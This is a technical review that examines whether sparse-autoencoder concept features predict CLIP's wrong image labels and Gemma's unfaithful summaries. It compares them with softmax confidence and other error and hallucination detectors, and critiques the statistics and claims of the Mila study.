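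ViT-B/16 was trained further on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise, using a separate copy of the model for each type and strength of distortion. On new blurred photographs, the original model was 64.9% accurate and the copy trained on the strongest blur was 75.3% accurate, which is about 30% fewer errors. Training on one type of distortion gave little or no benefit on the other. Accuracy on undistorted photographs hardly changed.

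The MIT team then trained SAEs on the outputs of each model's second-to-last layer. They used both clean and corrupted images, which avoids one weakness of the shuffling experiment, where the dictionary came only from intact photographs. For each patch of a photograph, they computed the cosine similarity between its features before and after blurring. The distribution of these similarities was nearly identical for the original model and the one trained on blur, with both types of SAE they tried.

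The model made far fewer errors on blurred photographs, yet blur disturbed its patch features about as much as before. This is evidence against a tight link between the size of the disturbance and the chance of a wrong label. Gao and colleagues similarly conclude that the gain in robustness may not depend closely on fundamental changes in what the model represents.

But the comparison could easily miss changes that affect the model's predictions. It covers the patches, while the classifier uses the class token. When the team applied the classifier to the class token at each intermediate layer, the correct label for blurred photographs appeared earlier in the retrained models than in the original. Retraining had therefore made a useful change before the end of the network, even though the patch features differed little. Each model also had its own SAEs, so similar distributions don't mean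 that the same features were active. And the cosine similarity between whole feature vectors can stay the same while the few features that distinguish "dog" from "mop" change a lot.

Repeating the measurement on the class token would address the first problem. Using one SAE for both models would address the second, and would also make it possible to compare each photograph's features before and after retraining. The most useful photographs would be those that only the retrained model classified correctly, since any feature that contributed to the original error should be weaker on them after retraining.

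## Predicting wrong labels from concept activations

Suresh and colleagues ran one direct test of whether concept activations can predict a wrong image label, which they report in an appendix. For 9,000 images, they compared CLIP's label with the correct ImageNet label and tried to predict the mismatches from the SAE features at layer 6, where shuffling raises L0 the most. They tested intact and shuffled photographs separately and scored the predictions by AUROC:

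| Predictor | Intact photographs | Shuffled in 56-pixel blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 at layer 6 | 64.8% ± 1.1 | 61.3% ± 1.6 |
| Pattern of concept activations | 64.5% ± 1.5 | 61.5% ± 1.3 |

These are means and standard deviations over ten rounds of cross-validation. In each round, the team fitted the predictor to nine tenths of the images and tested it on the rest. All four results are clearly above the 50% expected by chance, so the features at layer 6 carry a little information about errors.

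### Half a feature

The L0 predictor is a linear classifier with one number per image as its input. It can only learn whether a high or a low L0 goes with errors and where to set the threshold, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. The AUROC of 64.8% is therefore the probability that a misclassified photograph has a higher L0 than a correctly classified one, or a lower L0 if the classifier learned that direction. Suresh and colleagues don't report the direction, but their account, in which surplus concepts lead to errors, requires a higher L0 on misclassified images. The calculations below assume that they found a higher L0.

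The difference in L0 is probably tiny. If the scores are normally distributed with the same spread σ for correct and wrong labels, an AUROC of A corresponds to a gap between the two means of

d = √2 Φ⁻¹(A) σ

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. For 64.8%, the gap is 0.54σ. The published standard deviation at layer 6 is about 1.0 for intact photographs. If it describes variation between images, misclassified photographs have about half a feature more per token, out of 966.

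A single misplaced concept active on half the patches would be enough to produce this gap. A slightly busier background would also be enough, since cluttered scenes contain more edges and objects and are presumably harder to label. Comparing photographs of the same class, or with similar amounts of fine detail, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Partial least squares

The second predictor uses the activations of individual features, so it can in principle learn which concepts make a wrong label more or less likely. Ordinary regression would struggle because, with 49,152 features and only 8,100 training images, it could fit the model's errors on those images perfectly in infinitely many ways. Partial least squares (PLS) avoids this by first compressing the features into a few components, chosen for how well they track the outcome.

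The first component gives each feature a weight proportional to its covariance with the errors. This invented example has three features and four images:

| Image | "Mop" | "Dog" | "Grass" | Label | Component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | wrong | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | wrong | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | correct | −4 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 0 | correct | −3 |

"Mop" is somewhat stronger on the misclassified images, "dog" is much weaker on them, and "grass" is unrelated to the errors. Their covariances with the errors are in the ratio 1 : −2 : 0, so the component is the "mop" activation minus twice the "dog" activation, which separates the wrong labels from the correct ones.

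PLS then subtracts whatever this component explains and repeats the procedure on the remainder. The prediction from all the components together is

ĥ = X W (PᵀW)⁻¹ Qᵀ

Here X contains the activations, with one row per image, and W contains the weights. P measures how closely each feature follows each component, and Q measures how strongly each component predicts the outcome. The middle term is needed because PLS calculates the later weights from what is left of the activations after the earlier components are removed. Suresh and colleagues used four components when they applied the method to text summaries.

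If particular wrong concepts caused CLIP's errors, the pattern of activations should predict errors better than a bare count. It didn't, for either intact or shuffled images. This is evidence against the idea that it matters which concepts are active, but PLS could easily have missed the effect. It gives each feature a single weight for all 1,000 labels, yet an active "dog" feature suggests that CLIP is right when its label is "dog" and wrong when its label is "mop". The training set was also small, with about eight images per class if the classes were equally common.

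Another useful comparison would be PLS on each token's 768 raw activations. The SAEs at layer 6 reproduce 99% of the variance in these activations, so the raw activations might predict errors just as well as the named concepts.

### Why intact and shuffled photographs need separate tests

Shuffling raises L0 and also makes CLIP mislabel more images, so in a mixture of intact and shuffled photographs, L0 could seem to predict errors merely by detecting the shuffling. On the earlier mixture of ImageNet photographs and pencil sketches, a perfect sketch detector would predict errors with an AUROC of about 63%, nearly as high as L0's score on intact photographs. Suresh and colleagues tested intact and shuffled photographs separately, which makes their result more credible.

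The separate tests also weaken the link between error prediction and the rest of their study. Intact photographs contain no activations caused by shuffling, yet L0 predicts errors at least as well on them. Shuffling in 56-pixel blocks adds 21 active features per token, but the AUROC is 3.5 points lower than on intact photographs. Suresh and colleagues describe performance on the two groups as similar and note that errors on shuffled images are more common but not easier to predict. The test therefore gives no sign that the features added by distortion help predict errors.

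The random arrangement of the blocks probably also affects L0, and the standard deviation of L0 rises from 1.0 to 4.4. This extra variation could hide a real relationship between surplus features and errors. Shuffling each photograph several times and averaging its L0 would reduce the variation.

### Checking a thousand labels

To see what an AUROC of 64.8% means in practice, suppose someone uses L0 to decide which of CLIP's labels to check by hand. Assume again that the scores are normal with equal spread, and that 30% of the labels are wrong (Suresh and colleagues don't give the actual rate).

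Of 1,000 photographs, 300 then have wrong labels. Catching 80% of them means setting the threshold 0.84 standard deviations below the average score of the misclassified photographs. This is 0.30 standard deviations below the average of the correctly classified ones, so it flags about 62% of them as well:

| | Wrong label | Correct label | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 240 | 434 | 674 |
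| Not flagged | 60 | 266 | 326 |

Only about 36% of the flagged labels are wrong. Checking 674 photographs chosen at random would find about 202 errors, 38 fewer than checking the 674 that L0 flags. Among the unchecked labels, the error rate falls from 30% to 18%.

On shuffled photographs, more of the flags would be correct, but mainly because more of the labels are wrong. If 60% of the labels were wrong, catching 80% of the errors with an AUROC of 61.3% would mean that 64% of the flags were correct, compared with 60% if every image were flagged.

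The threshold for intact images doesn't work for shuffled ones. It would be an L0 of about 966, while photographs shuffled in 56-pixel blocks average 987. It would flag nearly all of these shuffled photographs, whether or not CLIP had labelled them correctly. A user would need to know how distorted an image was before using its L0 to predict whether its label was wrong.

### CLIP's own confidence

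There is a much simpler way to predict errors, which needs no SAE. A softmax function turns CLIP's similarities between an image and the candidate labels into probabilities:

p_j = exp(cos_j / τ) / Σ exp(cos_k / τ), summed over all labels k

Here cos_j is the similarity for label j, and τ, the temperature, is a constant learned in training. The largest probability is the model's confidence in its answer. With only two candidate labels and τ = 0.01, similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 give a confidence of 88%, while 0.30 and 0.29 give 73%. Confidence therefore falls when a second label fits nearly as well as the first.

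Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this maximum softmax probability as a baseline for both error prediction and shift detection. They warned that the probability is misleading on its own, and showed this by listing its average on misclassified examples. Ranking examples by this probability can still be useful, because a wrong answer with 85% confidence stands out if most correct answers get 99%.

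Softmax confidence is still a standard score for predicting errors in models like CLIP. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) describes it as easy to compute from CLIP's similarities. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) keeps this score but trains the model with artificial image features to make it less overconfident.

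Suresh and colleagues compare their concept method with established detectors on text tasks, but they don't compare L0 with CLIP's confidence. They already needed CLIP's similarities to get the labels, so the comparison would have taken almost no extra work.

The nearest available figures come from Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, who predicted the errors of a CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet-1k:

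| Predictor | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Entropy (how evenly the probability is spread over the labels) | 78.3% |
| A network trained on the image vector alone | 78.7% |
| Softmax confidence | 80.8% |
| BayesVLM (estimates the uncertainty of both encoders) | 81.5% |
| ViLU (a network trained on the image vector and the label vectors) | 89.5% |

L0 and the PLS pattern in the Mila study can be compared directly because both predict the same errors on the same images. Comparing L0's 64.8% with softmax confidence's 80.8% is almost as direct. The architecture, task and 1,000 labels match, but the Mila study used OpenCLIP weights trained on LAION, and its 9,000 images may differ in difficulty from those in the ViLU test.

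These differences are unlikely to account for 16 points. Lafon and colleagues repeated the test with two other CLIP models and two SigLIP models, and softmax confidence scored between 81.0% and 86.8%. It can do much worse on other kinds of images. It scored only 64.1% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, and CLIP labels 35.8% of those correctly. But for ordinary ImageNet photographs, confidence is very probably the better predictor.

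Under the same assumptions as before, the practical difference is large. To catch 240 of 300 errors, a user would have to accept this many false alarms:

| Predictor | Correct labels flagged, out of 700 | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | 434 | 36% |
| Softmax confidence | 244 | 50% |
| ViLU | 123 | 66% |

The assumption of normal scores seems reasonable for the last two rows. It implies that catching 95% of errors would flag 66% of the correct labels with softmax confidence and 45% with ViLU. Lafon and colleagues report 71.3% and 47.4%.

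### Knowing which label the model chose

ViLU's network takes three vectors as input: CLIP's vector for the image, its vector for the predicted label, and a weighted mixture of the vectors for all the candidate labels, with weights that depend on the image. It outputs the probability that the predicted label is wrong. Lafon and colleagues trained it on images with known labels and gave errors extra weight when they were rarer than correct answers.

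Most of ViLU's improvement comes from combining information about the image with the label CLIP predicted for it. With only the image vector as input, ViLU scores 78.7%, slightly below softmax confidence. Adding the vector for the predicted label raises the score to 88.8%, and adding the mixture raises it to 89.5%. ViLU detected some errors that softmax confidence missed, such as a container ship labelled "ocean liner".

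This may help explain the weak result from the concept pattern. Like the image-only network, the PLS model doesn't take the predicted label as input. A fairer test of concept features would include it, perhaps by fitting separate weights for groups of related labels or by comparing the image's features with the usual features for its predicted label. SAID, the shift detector based on several layers, already makes this comparison, but its evaluation measured how well it finds unusual images, not wrong labels.

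The missing label can't be the whole explanation, because the image-only network still scores 14 points higher than the PLS model. Its advantages are that it uses the final image vector instead of layer 6, it isn't linear, and it probably had far more training images. Running PLS on the SAE features of the last layer would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of layer.

A predictor that has to be trained may also fail on images unlike its training data. Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then tested it on altered ones. Here are the false positive rates at a true positive rate of 95%, where lower is better:

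| Predictor | New photographs (ImageNet-V2) | Pencil sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 71.7% | 70.9% |
| Image-only network | 77.3% | 86.6% |
| ViLU | 54.8% | 73.1% |
| ViLU, after five labelled examples per class | 52.7% | 54.4% |

On sketches, ViLU lost all of its advantage until it was trained on some labelled ones, and the image-only network did far worse than before. Softmax confidence did about as well on sketches as on ordinary photographs (70.9% against 71.3%). A concept-based predictor would face the same difficulty as the other trained networks, and its developers would most want it to work on distorted images.

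### Comparing failure detectors fairly

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue that research on this problem has split into separate fields that rarely test their methods against each other. They say an evaluation should use one score that also accounts for the classifier's accuracy, cover many causes of failure, and test whether a method detects the classifier's actual errors rather than unusual images.

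The first requirement matters because some methods change the classifier and therefore its errors. On CIFAR-100, the trained error predictor ConfidNet had a higher AUROC (88.9%) than softmax confidence averaged over 50 runs with random units switched off (87.5%). But the averaging also raised the classifier's accuracy from 73.3% to 75.5%, so fewer errors went undetected overall.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) for this reason. It is the error rate among the answers a detector keeps, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. The averaged softmax scored 6.7% and ConfidNet 7.3%, which reverses their AUROC ranking.

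Using an SAE only to read activations doesn't change CLIP's labels, so L0 and confidence can be tested against the same errors on the same images. AUROC is adequate for that comparison, but less adequate for comparing intact with shuffled photographs, because the errors differ. The Mila test meets the requirement to use actual errors, but it covers only one kind of damage at one block size.

When Jaeger and colleagues put methods from the separate fields through the same tests, none beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures. Their tests included a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on each dataset, and one of the methods used its internal activations. This was the Mahalanobis distance, the measure that the RMDS detector builds on. The table shows how well each score predicted the transformer's errors:

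| Test images | Accuracy | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 98.8% | 94.9% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.2% | 92.8% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 91.6% | 90.3% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 77.0% | 87.3% | 81.8% |
| BREEDS (ImageNet photographs in broad classes) | 97.9% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| BREEDS, new kinds of animals and objects from the same classes | 75.9% | 78.2% | 63.4% |

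Softmax confidence scores higher in every row, and corruption lowers its score by only two or three points. The distance scores higher when the unfamiliar images belong to no known class. With CIFAR-100 images given to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the distance scored 98.2% and softmax confidence 97.2%. A score based on internal activations can therefore recognise unfamiliar objects very well and still predict ordinary errors poorly. The high AUROCs of SAID and similar detectors for shift detection are weak evidence that they would predict misclassifications.

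These results are not directly comparable with the Mila test. The transformers were fine-tuned for small sets of classes and made far fewer errors than CLIP probably does on ImageNet, and the images were corrupted by blur, noise and similar damage instead of shuffling. The results still support the claim that error prediction usually gets a little harder on damaged images, so the drop in L0's score after shuffling is not unusual.

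Jaeger and colleagues also found a rounding problem that could make softmax confidence look worse than it is when compared with other methods. A very confident network gives many of its answers a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the ranking among those answers is lost. With the usual 32-bit numbers, this happened to 82% of the transformer's answers on CIFAR-10 and lowered the AUROC from 94.9% to 85.9%. Computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers or adjusting the temperature first fixes the problem. It probably happens less often when CLIP chooses among 1,000 similar labels, but a comparison with L0 should still use one of these fixes.

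### What L0 could add to confidence

A weak predictor can be useful if it catches errors that a stronger one misses. CLIP sometimes gives a wrong label with high confidence. In an example from Lafon and colleagues, it calls an American Eskimo dog a Siberian husky. If L0 were high on such images, it would help detect these errors despite its low AUROC.

The likely benefit is easy to estimate. Suppose L0 and confidence are unrelated to each other among the correct labels and among the wrong ones, with normal scores of equal spread as before. The gaps between the means then combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

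√(0.54² + 1.23²) ≈ 1.34

where 1.23 is the gap that corresponds to an AUROC of 80.8%. The combined AUROC is about 83%, a gain of two points. In practice, cluttered or ambiguous photographs may well have both a high L0 and a low confidence, and the gain would then probably be smaller.

Knowing which concepts are active might improve error prediction more than knowing how many are, particularly if the predictor also gets the label. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) covers a related approach, detecting failures with concepts that people can understand. Such a detector could be more useful even at the same AUROC, because a warning that the "dog" feature was active on an image labelled "mop" gives the user something to check. To test whether individual SAE features help, a researcher could fit one predictor to CLIP's confidence and label, fit another to the same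 inputs plus the features, and compare the two on new images with the same degree of distortion.

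## Predicting unfaithful summaries in a text model

Suresh and colleagues write in their abstract that hallucinations can be "reliably predicted" from concept patterns. Their main evidence comes from Gemma 2B-IT, a small Google language model trained to follow instructions. The model works only with text, and this experiment used ordinary articles with no shuffling or corruption. The shuffled-text test used a different model, Pythia.

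### From an article to a score

The team asked Gemma for a concise summary of each of 1,006 articles from the Vectara hallucination leaderboard, which ranks language models by how faithfully they summarise. HHEM-2.1, a separate model built to detect hallucinations, then scored each summary against its article from 0 (no hallucination) to 1 (most hallucinated).

To predict these scores, Suresh and colleagues ran the articles through published SAEs, each with 16,384 features, for five of Gemma's layers. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each article and fitted partial least squares (PLS), the method they also used for CLIP's labels. They did not give the predictor the summary.

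Layer 11 gave the best result, an R² of 0.271 on articles left out of the fitting. With h for a summary's score, ĥ for the prediction and h̄ for the average score,

R² = 1 − Σ(h − ĥ)² / Σ(h − h̄)²

Predicting the average for every article gives an R² of 0, and perfect prediction gives 1. The concepts at layer 11 give an R² of 0.271, which leaves 72.9% of the variation unexplained. The typical error is therefore √0.729, or about 0.85, times the error from predicting the average.

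Some of the unexplained variation may come from HHEM, since automatic ratings of faithfulness are noisy. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) compares several models' ratings of the same 450 texts written by Llama 2. GPT-4o rated 38% of them as hallucinated, while o3 rated 64% as hallucinated. That kind of disagreement can't be predicted from the article alone.

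The Mila group also predicted whether each score would be above or below the median, and was right 73.0 ± 5.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the errors are split equally between the two halves, then among 1,000 articles the predictor would correctly flag 365 of the 500 with above-median scores and wrongly flag 135 of the other 500. The median splits the scores in half but doesn't separate faithful summaries from hallucinated ones, and its value isn't reported, so some above-median summaries may be fairly faithful.

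At layer 18, the deepest one tested, prediction was no better than chance. Suresh and colleagues take this as further evidence that "conceptual wandering" happens in the middle layers. But these articles were intact, so the test can't show where a model responds to missing structure. The deepest layer (numbered 17 in the paper's tables) did predict wrong answers to trivia questions better than chance, with an AUROC of 59.1%.

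### Difficult articles

Because the predictor uses only the article, it may simply recognise articles that are hard to summarise. In one published example, Gemma's summary of a football article called Thomas Tuchel a midfielder, although he is a manager and the article never mentions him. If football articles contain many names that are easy to mix up, features for football will predict errors without causing them.

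Article length could have a similar effect, because the team used each feature's highest activation in an article. A feature that fires at random on one token in 1,000 will fire at least once in 18% of 200-token articles and 63% of 1,000-token articles. The active features therefore indicate an article's length, which may well affect how faithfully Gemma summarises it.

A predictor based on length and topic would be an easy baseline, but Suresh and colleagues don't report one. Another good test would be to use Gemma's concepts to predict other models' scores on the same articles, since the leaderboard gives every model the same prompt. If the concepts predicted those scores equally well, they would mostly be measuring the difficulty of the article.

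This matters a great deal for the claim that removing the concepts removes the errors, but not for someone who only wants a warning of errors.

### Wrong answers to questions

An appendix extends the method to question answering. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, TriviaQA tests general knowledge, and CoQA asks questions about a passage that it supplies. These are the AUROCs for telling wrong answers from right ones:

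| Predictor | TruthfulQA (written answers) | TriviaQA | CoQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts at layer 11 | 60.0% | 70.8% | 53.9% |
| Lexical similarity | 47.0% | 68.9% | 66.4% |
| EigenScore | 53.9% | 66.3% | 62.3% |
| Normalised entropy | 51.1% | 51.0% | 49.9% |
| Perplexity | 50.0% | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| Energy | 47.2% | 50.0% | 50.4% |

Lexical similarity measures how many words several answers to the same question share, and EigenScore measures how much the model's activations vary between such answers. The other three rivals are based on the probabilities or raw scores that the model gives to possible words. (The TruthfulQA column marks answers by their word overlap with reference answers, using a measure called BLEU. Three similar measures gave slightly lower results for the concepts.)

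Suresh and colleagues write that their method significantly outperforms the others on every test except CoQA. Its lead over lexical similarity on TriviaQA is 1.9 points, which is less than the standard deviation of either method across the ten folds (2.6 and 2.9). The lead is clearer on TruthfulQA, but 60% is still a weak result. CoQA is the closest of these tests to summarisation, because the answer should come from the supplied text, and their method scores 12.5 points below lexical similarity on it.

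The results at chance also look odd. On CoQA, perplexity scored 50.0% with a standard deviation of 0.0. A useless predictor would normally score a few points above or below 50% in each fold. Scoring exactly 50% every time suggests that nearly all the answers had the same perplexity score, perhaps because of a rounding or programming problem.

In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested three of these methods on TriviaQA with a larger model, Gemma-2-9B. Lexical similarity scored 65.4% and EigenScore 61.5%, both a little below the Mila figures. Normalised entropy scored 70.9%, about 20 points higher than in the Mila test and the same as the concepts at layer 11. The difference in models might explain part of this gap, but the other two methods didn't improve with the larger model.

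With Llama 2, Xiong and colleagues report 51% and 68% for perplexity on two sets of texts based on source documents, 56% and 61% for energy, and 59% and 61% for normalised entropy. These are still weak predictors, but most of the figures are above chance. (The paper gives identical figures for the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on all three methods, so some of them may be copying errors.)

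A larger problem with the comparison is that PLS learned from labelled examples from the same test, while the other five methods used no labels. Chen and colleagues' results show that this can matter a lot. SAPLMA, a classifier trained on raw activations without an SAE, scored 79.1% on the collection it was trained on, where the best method without labels scored 64.3%. On TriviaQA, which it wasn't trained on, SAPLMA scored 64.3%, while lexical similarity, which uses no labels, scored 65.4%. Comparing PLS with a classifier like SAPLMA, trained on the same folds, would have been fairer. PLS does have the advantage of needing only the question, whereas the other five methods need at least part of an answer.

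### Setting ten features to zero

Suresh and colleagues then tried to reduce hallucinations by switching off ten features at layer 11. They set the ten activations to zero, ran the result through the SAE's decoder and added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct in the first place. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

x′ = x − Σ fⱼ(x) dⱼ, summed over the ten features

This method is careful because the SAE's own inaccuracy doesn't affect the summary. For the 252 articles with the worst original summaries, the mean score fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

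The choice of those 252 articles probably accounts for some of the improvement. Gemma ran at temperature zero, so without an edit it would write the same summary again. Any edit that changes the wording produces a new summary, though, and if the first one was among the worst, the second will tend to score better. Suppose the mean over all articles was 0.4 (the paper doesn't give it) and the edit had no effect on the average. A correlation of 0.63 between old and new scores would then bring the worst quarter down to

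0.4 + 0.63 × (0.91 − 0.4) ≈ 0.72

which is the reported result. The real correlation could be higher, in which case the edit did help. Results for all 1,006 articles would settle much of this, and would also show whether some good summaries got worse.

Switching off ten randomly chosen active features would be the natural control, but Suresh and colleagues don't report one. They also don't describe choosing the ten features on one set of articles and testing them on another.

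A study with random controls found only small benefits from editing features. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) edited single features in two Gemma 3 models as they answered multiple-choice questions. They chose features that predicted errors and pointed towards or away from the right answer. Across 41,280 feature edits, made at the question or the answer options, 35 wrong answers became right and 36 right answers became wrong. Editing the chosen features corrected 0.189% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random features. Editing ten features together could have a bigger effect, and a summary can change more gradually than a choice between letters. But testing only the worst cases can mislead, because it would count the repairs and miss the new errors, which were about as common in this study.

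Another weakness is that the ranking used to pick the ten features, variable importance in projection (VIP), squares each feature's weight, which removes the sign. In the earlier PLS example with three features and one component, "mop" had a weight of 1 and "dog" a weight of −2. Their VIP scores would be 0.77 and 1.55, so "dog" would be the first feature to switch off, although it was stronger on the correctly labelled images. Unless the team also checked the signs, some of the ten "hallucination-associated" features could instead be associated with faithful summaries.

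Xiong and colleagues describe a feature in Llama 3.1 that predicts errors well because it is active just before the model invents a number or a date. When they set the feature to zero in a text that gave no age for a person, the model still made one up. When they raised it far above its usual level, the model wrote "an unspecified age" instead. They suggest that the feature represents the possibility that a detail is unsupported. This case study used only a handful of prompts, but it shows that the best response to a predictive feature may be to strengthen it rather than suppress it.

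The lower scores may not always mean better summaries. For example, the summary with the invented completion date described a review of care homes in Wales, while the new version only states what the article is about and scores 0.95 lower. A summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, and Suresh and colleagues report no measure of how informative the summaries were. In another example, the original was a single vague sentence about staying positive, and the new version instead added details, including the name of the boy's illness. The faults listed for that original are vagueness and omission, not fabrication, so HHEM's score seems to reflect more than unsupported claims.

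### A primitive mechanism, or ready for deployment

In the paper, Suresh and colleagues call the suppression of features "a primitive mechanism to tamp down this tendency to hallucinate." Mila's public article about the study, which has a section headed "Ready for deployment", presents a method to "detect and eliminate hallucinations" that companies can easily add to existing AI tools.

The paper's description fits the evidence much better. After suppression, the worst quarter of summaries still had a mean score of 0.72 out of a maximum of 1. There are no published results for the other three quarters, which a company would also have to run through the system or correctly exclude. The paper also states that its findings may not apply to the largest models, which have tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, compared with about two billion for Gemma 2B.

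Mila's article also conflates separate experiments. It describes the pictures from the noise experiment as concepts that "the LLM imagines", but they came from CLIP's image encoder. A reader could easily conclude that one model was given noise, developed extra concepts and then hallucinated because of them.

Xiong and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, telling Llama 2 which parts of its text their detector had flagged and asking it to revise them. Human raters judged 71% of 45 texts as hallucinated before the revision and 56% afterwards, a difference of seven texts.

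### Later SAE predictors

None of the later studies repeats the summarisation experiment with Gemma 2B-IT, but Nourbakhsh and colleagues nearly repeat one of the question-answering tests. They predicted wrong answers to multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions using only the features active on the question, with an AUROC of 62.2%. Suresh and colleagues got 61% to 64% at their better layers. The agreement across different models and SAEs suggests that the effect is real, though small.

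Prediction improves a good deal once the predictor can use later parts of the text. These are averages over the eight collections of questions that Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested:

| Where the features are read | AUROC for wrong answers |
| --- | --- |
| Question | 56.9% |
| Answer options | 66.2% |
| Last token before the answer | 71.5% |
| Reasoning written by the model | 74.0% |

Xiong and colleagues built RAGLens, a detector that uses features from across the finished answer and scores between 84% and 90% on two collections of texts based on source documents. It picks the 1,000 features that carry the most information about hallucination and adds up their separate effects. Its scores are strong evidence that SAE features can help identify unfaithful text, but they don't support a claim about predicting errors from the prompt, because RAGLens works only after the text is written. The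 middle layers worked best for summaries and answers to questions, as they did in the Mila experiment.

It is less clear that the detector works because of the concepts themselves. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the SAE features with Llama 2's raw activations, the detector performed about equally well if it could use many of them. The SAE features worked better when the detector could use only a few inputs, a limit that makes its warnings easier to inspect.

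The same question applies to the HalluSAE detector. Chen and colleagues picked 100 features whose directions favoured the wrong answer over the right one, and reached 92.9% on questions like those in the training set and 80.4% on TriviaQA. With 100 random features from the same layers, the figures were 76% and 68%, so selection seemed to matter. But when Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted the method to Gemma 3 and multiple-choice questions, the selected features scored 77.5% and random active features scored 76.1%. They used two fixed layers instead of searching for the best ones, which may have weakened the method. Even so, a similar control could change the interpretation of the Mila result, since random features might predict HHEM's scores nearly as well as the full set.

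Nourbakhsh and colleagues also checked whether features depended on the prompt's format, the letter of the right answer, the order of the options or the topic. The check is strict, because a feature fails if it ranks in the top fifth on any of these four measures. If the measures were unrelated, 59% of all features would fail in a given setting. Of the 711 features that the adapted detector used, 95.5% failed in every setting where it used them. This much higher rate adds to the suspicion that predictors of this kind rely partly on the type of question or document.

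Such a predictor may not work on documents that differ from those it was trained on. With Llama 2 7B, a RAGLens detector trained on AggreFact, a collection of news summaries, scored 83.3% on new examples from AggreFact but 53.3% on RAGTruth, which mixes summaries with other tasks. A detector trained on the more varied RAGTruth scored 80.2% on AggreFact. Suresh and colleagues fitted and tested their summary predictor on a single collection of articles, so we don't know how well it would work on other documents.

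## Vision encoders inside models that describe images

The Gemma summaries involved no images, and CLIP only assigns labels, so neither of the Mila group's error tests connects a vision transformer's features with a false statement. Vision-language models allow a more direct test. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model that several of the studies below use, a CLIP vision transformer turns the image into tokens, a small connecting network converts them for a language model, and the language model writes about the picture word by word. With v for the image and E(v) for the encoder's tokens, each word comes from the distribution

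p(next word | E(v), prompt, words so far)

An object hallucination is a mention of an object that isn't in the picture. The language model never receives the pixels, so all its information about a particular image comes through E(v). But the prompt and the words generated so far also influence the next word, so the model can mention an absent object even if nothing is wrong with E(v).

### Where a false boat comes from

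*SAVE* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a landscape caption that mentions a boat floating in the distance, although the picture contains no boat. The encoder might have activated a boat feature on a patch of water. Or the encoder might have encoded the water correctly, and the language model processed the tokens incorrectly. Or the language model might have predicted "boat" simply from the preceding words, "In the distance, a". The probability of "boat" jumped near the last layer of the language model, which fits the third explanation best, although a weak boat signal from the encoder could also take effect late.

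Earlier work mostly attributed errors in image descriptions to the stages after the vision encoder. *From Pixels to Tokens* (2024) tested the vision transformer in MiniGPT-v2 by attaching an object detector to it, and concluded that a mismatch between the encoder's features and the language model's interpretation of them was a primary cause. *ClearSight* (2025) found that the language model combines image and text in its middle layers but pays too little attention to the image there, and so relies on what usually appears in such a text.

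In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a simple test to sort individual errors. They replaced the image with plain grey, kept the caption, and checked whether the model still predicted the false word at the same place. If it did, they counted the hallucination as language-based, and otherwise as image-sensitive. The label "language-based" is not fully reliable, because the encoder also produces tokens for a grey image, and those tokens could contain misleading features. Still, if the model predicts a false boat even after the whole landscape is removed, the error probably doesn't come from how the encoder processed that landscape.

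### Two kinds of error in POPE

Most of these studies use the CHAIR benchmark, the POPE benchmark, or both. CHAIR compares the objects named in a caption with the labelled objects in the photograph. CHAIR-S is the share of captions with at least one false object, and CHAIR-I is the share of all object mentions that are false. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a boat in the image?", scored by accuracy and F1. The absent objects in these questions are arbitrary in the "random" set, common in the "popular" set, and related to what the picture shows in the "adversarial" set.

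A wrong answer in POPE can be a false yes, which is a hallucination, or a false no, which is an oversight. Papers often treat any drop in the scores as more hallucination, but accuracy and F1 together allow the two to be separated. If A is the accuracy and T the share of all questions that get a correct yes, then

F1 = 2T / (2T + 1 − A)

T = F1 × (1 − A) / (2 × (1 − F1))

Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, so 0.5 − T is the share of all questions that the model wrongly answers "no". The remaining errors are wrong "yes" answers. Separating the two kinds of error changes the meaning of several results below.

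### Tokens that move too easily

Seo, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Epistemic Uncertainty of Visual Tokens for Object Hallucinations* that unreliable tokens in the vision encoder are a key factor in object hallucination. They use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean uncertainty that comes from the model's parameters rather than from noise in the data, and that more training could reduce. They first measured it with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same image through the encoder many times, switching off random units each time. A token that varies a lot between runs has high uncertainty.

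They then grouped the data by the average variance of the most uncertain tokens and compared the groups' hallucination scores. Groups with higher variance had higher CHAIR-S and CHAIR-I and lower F1, and a rank correlation test gave p-values below 0.05 for all three.
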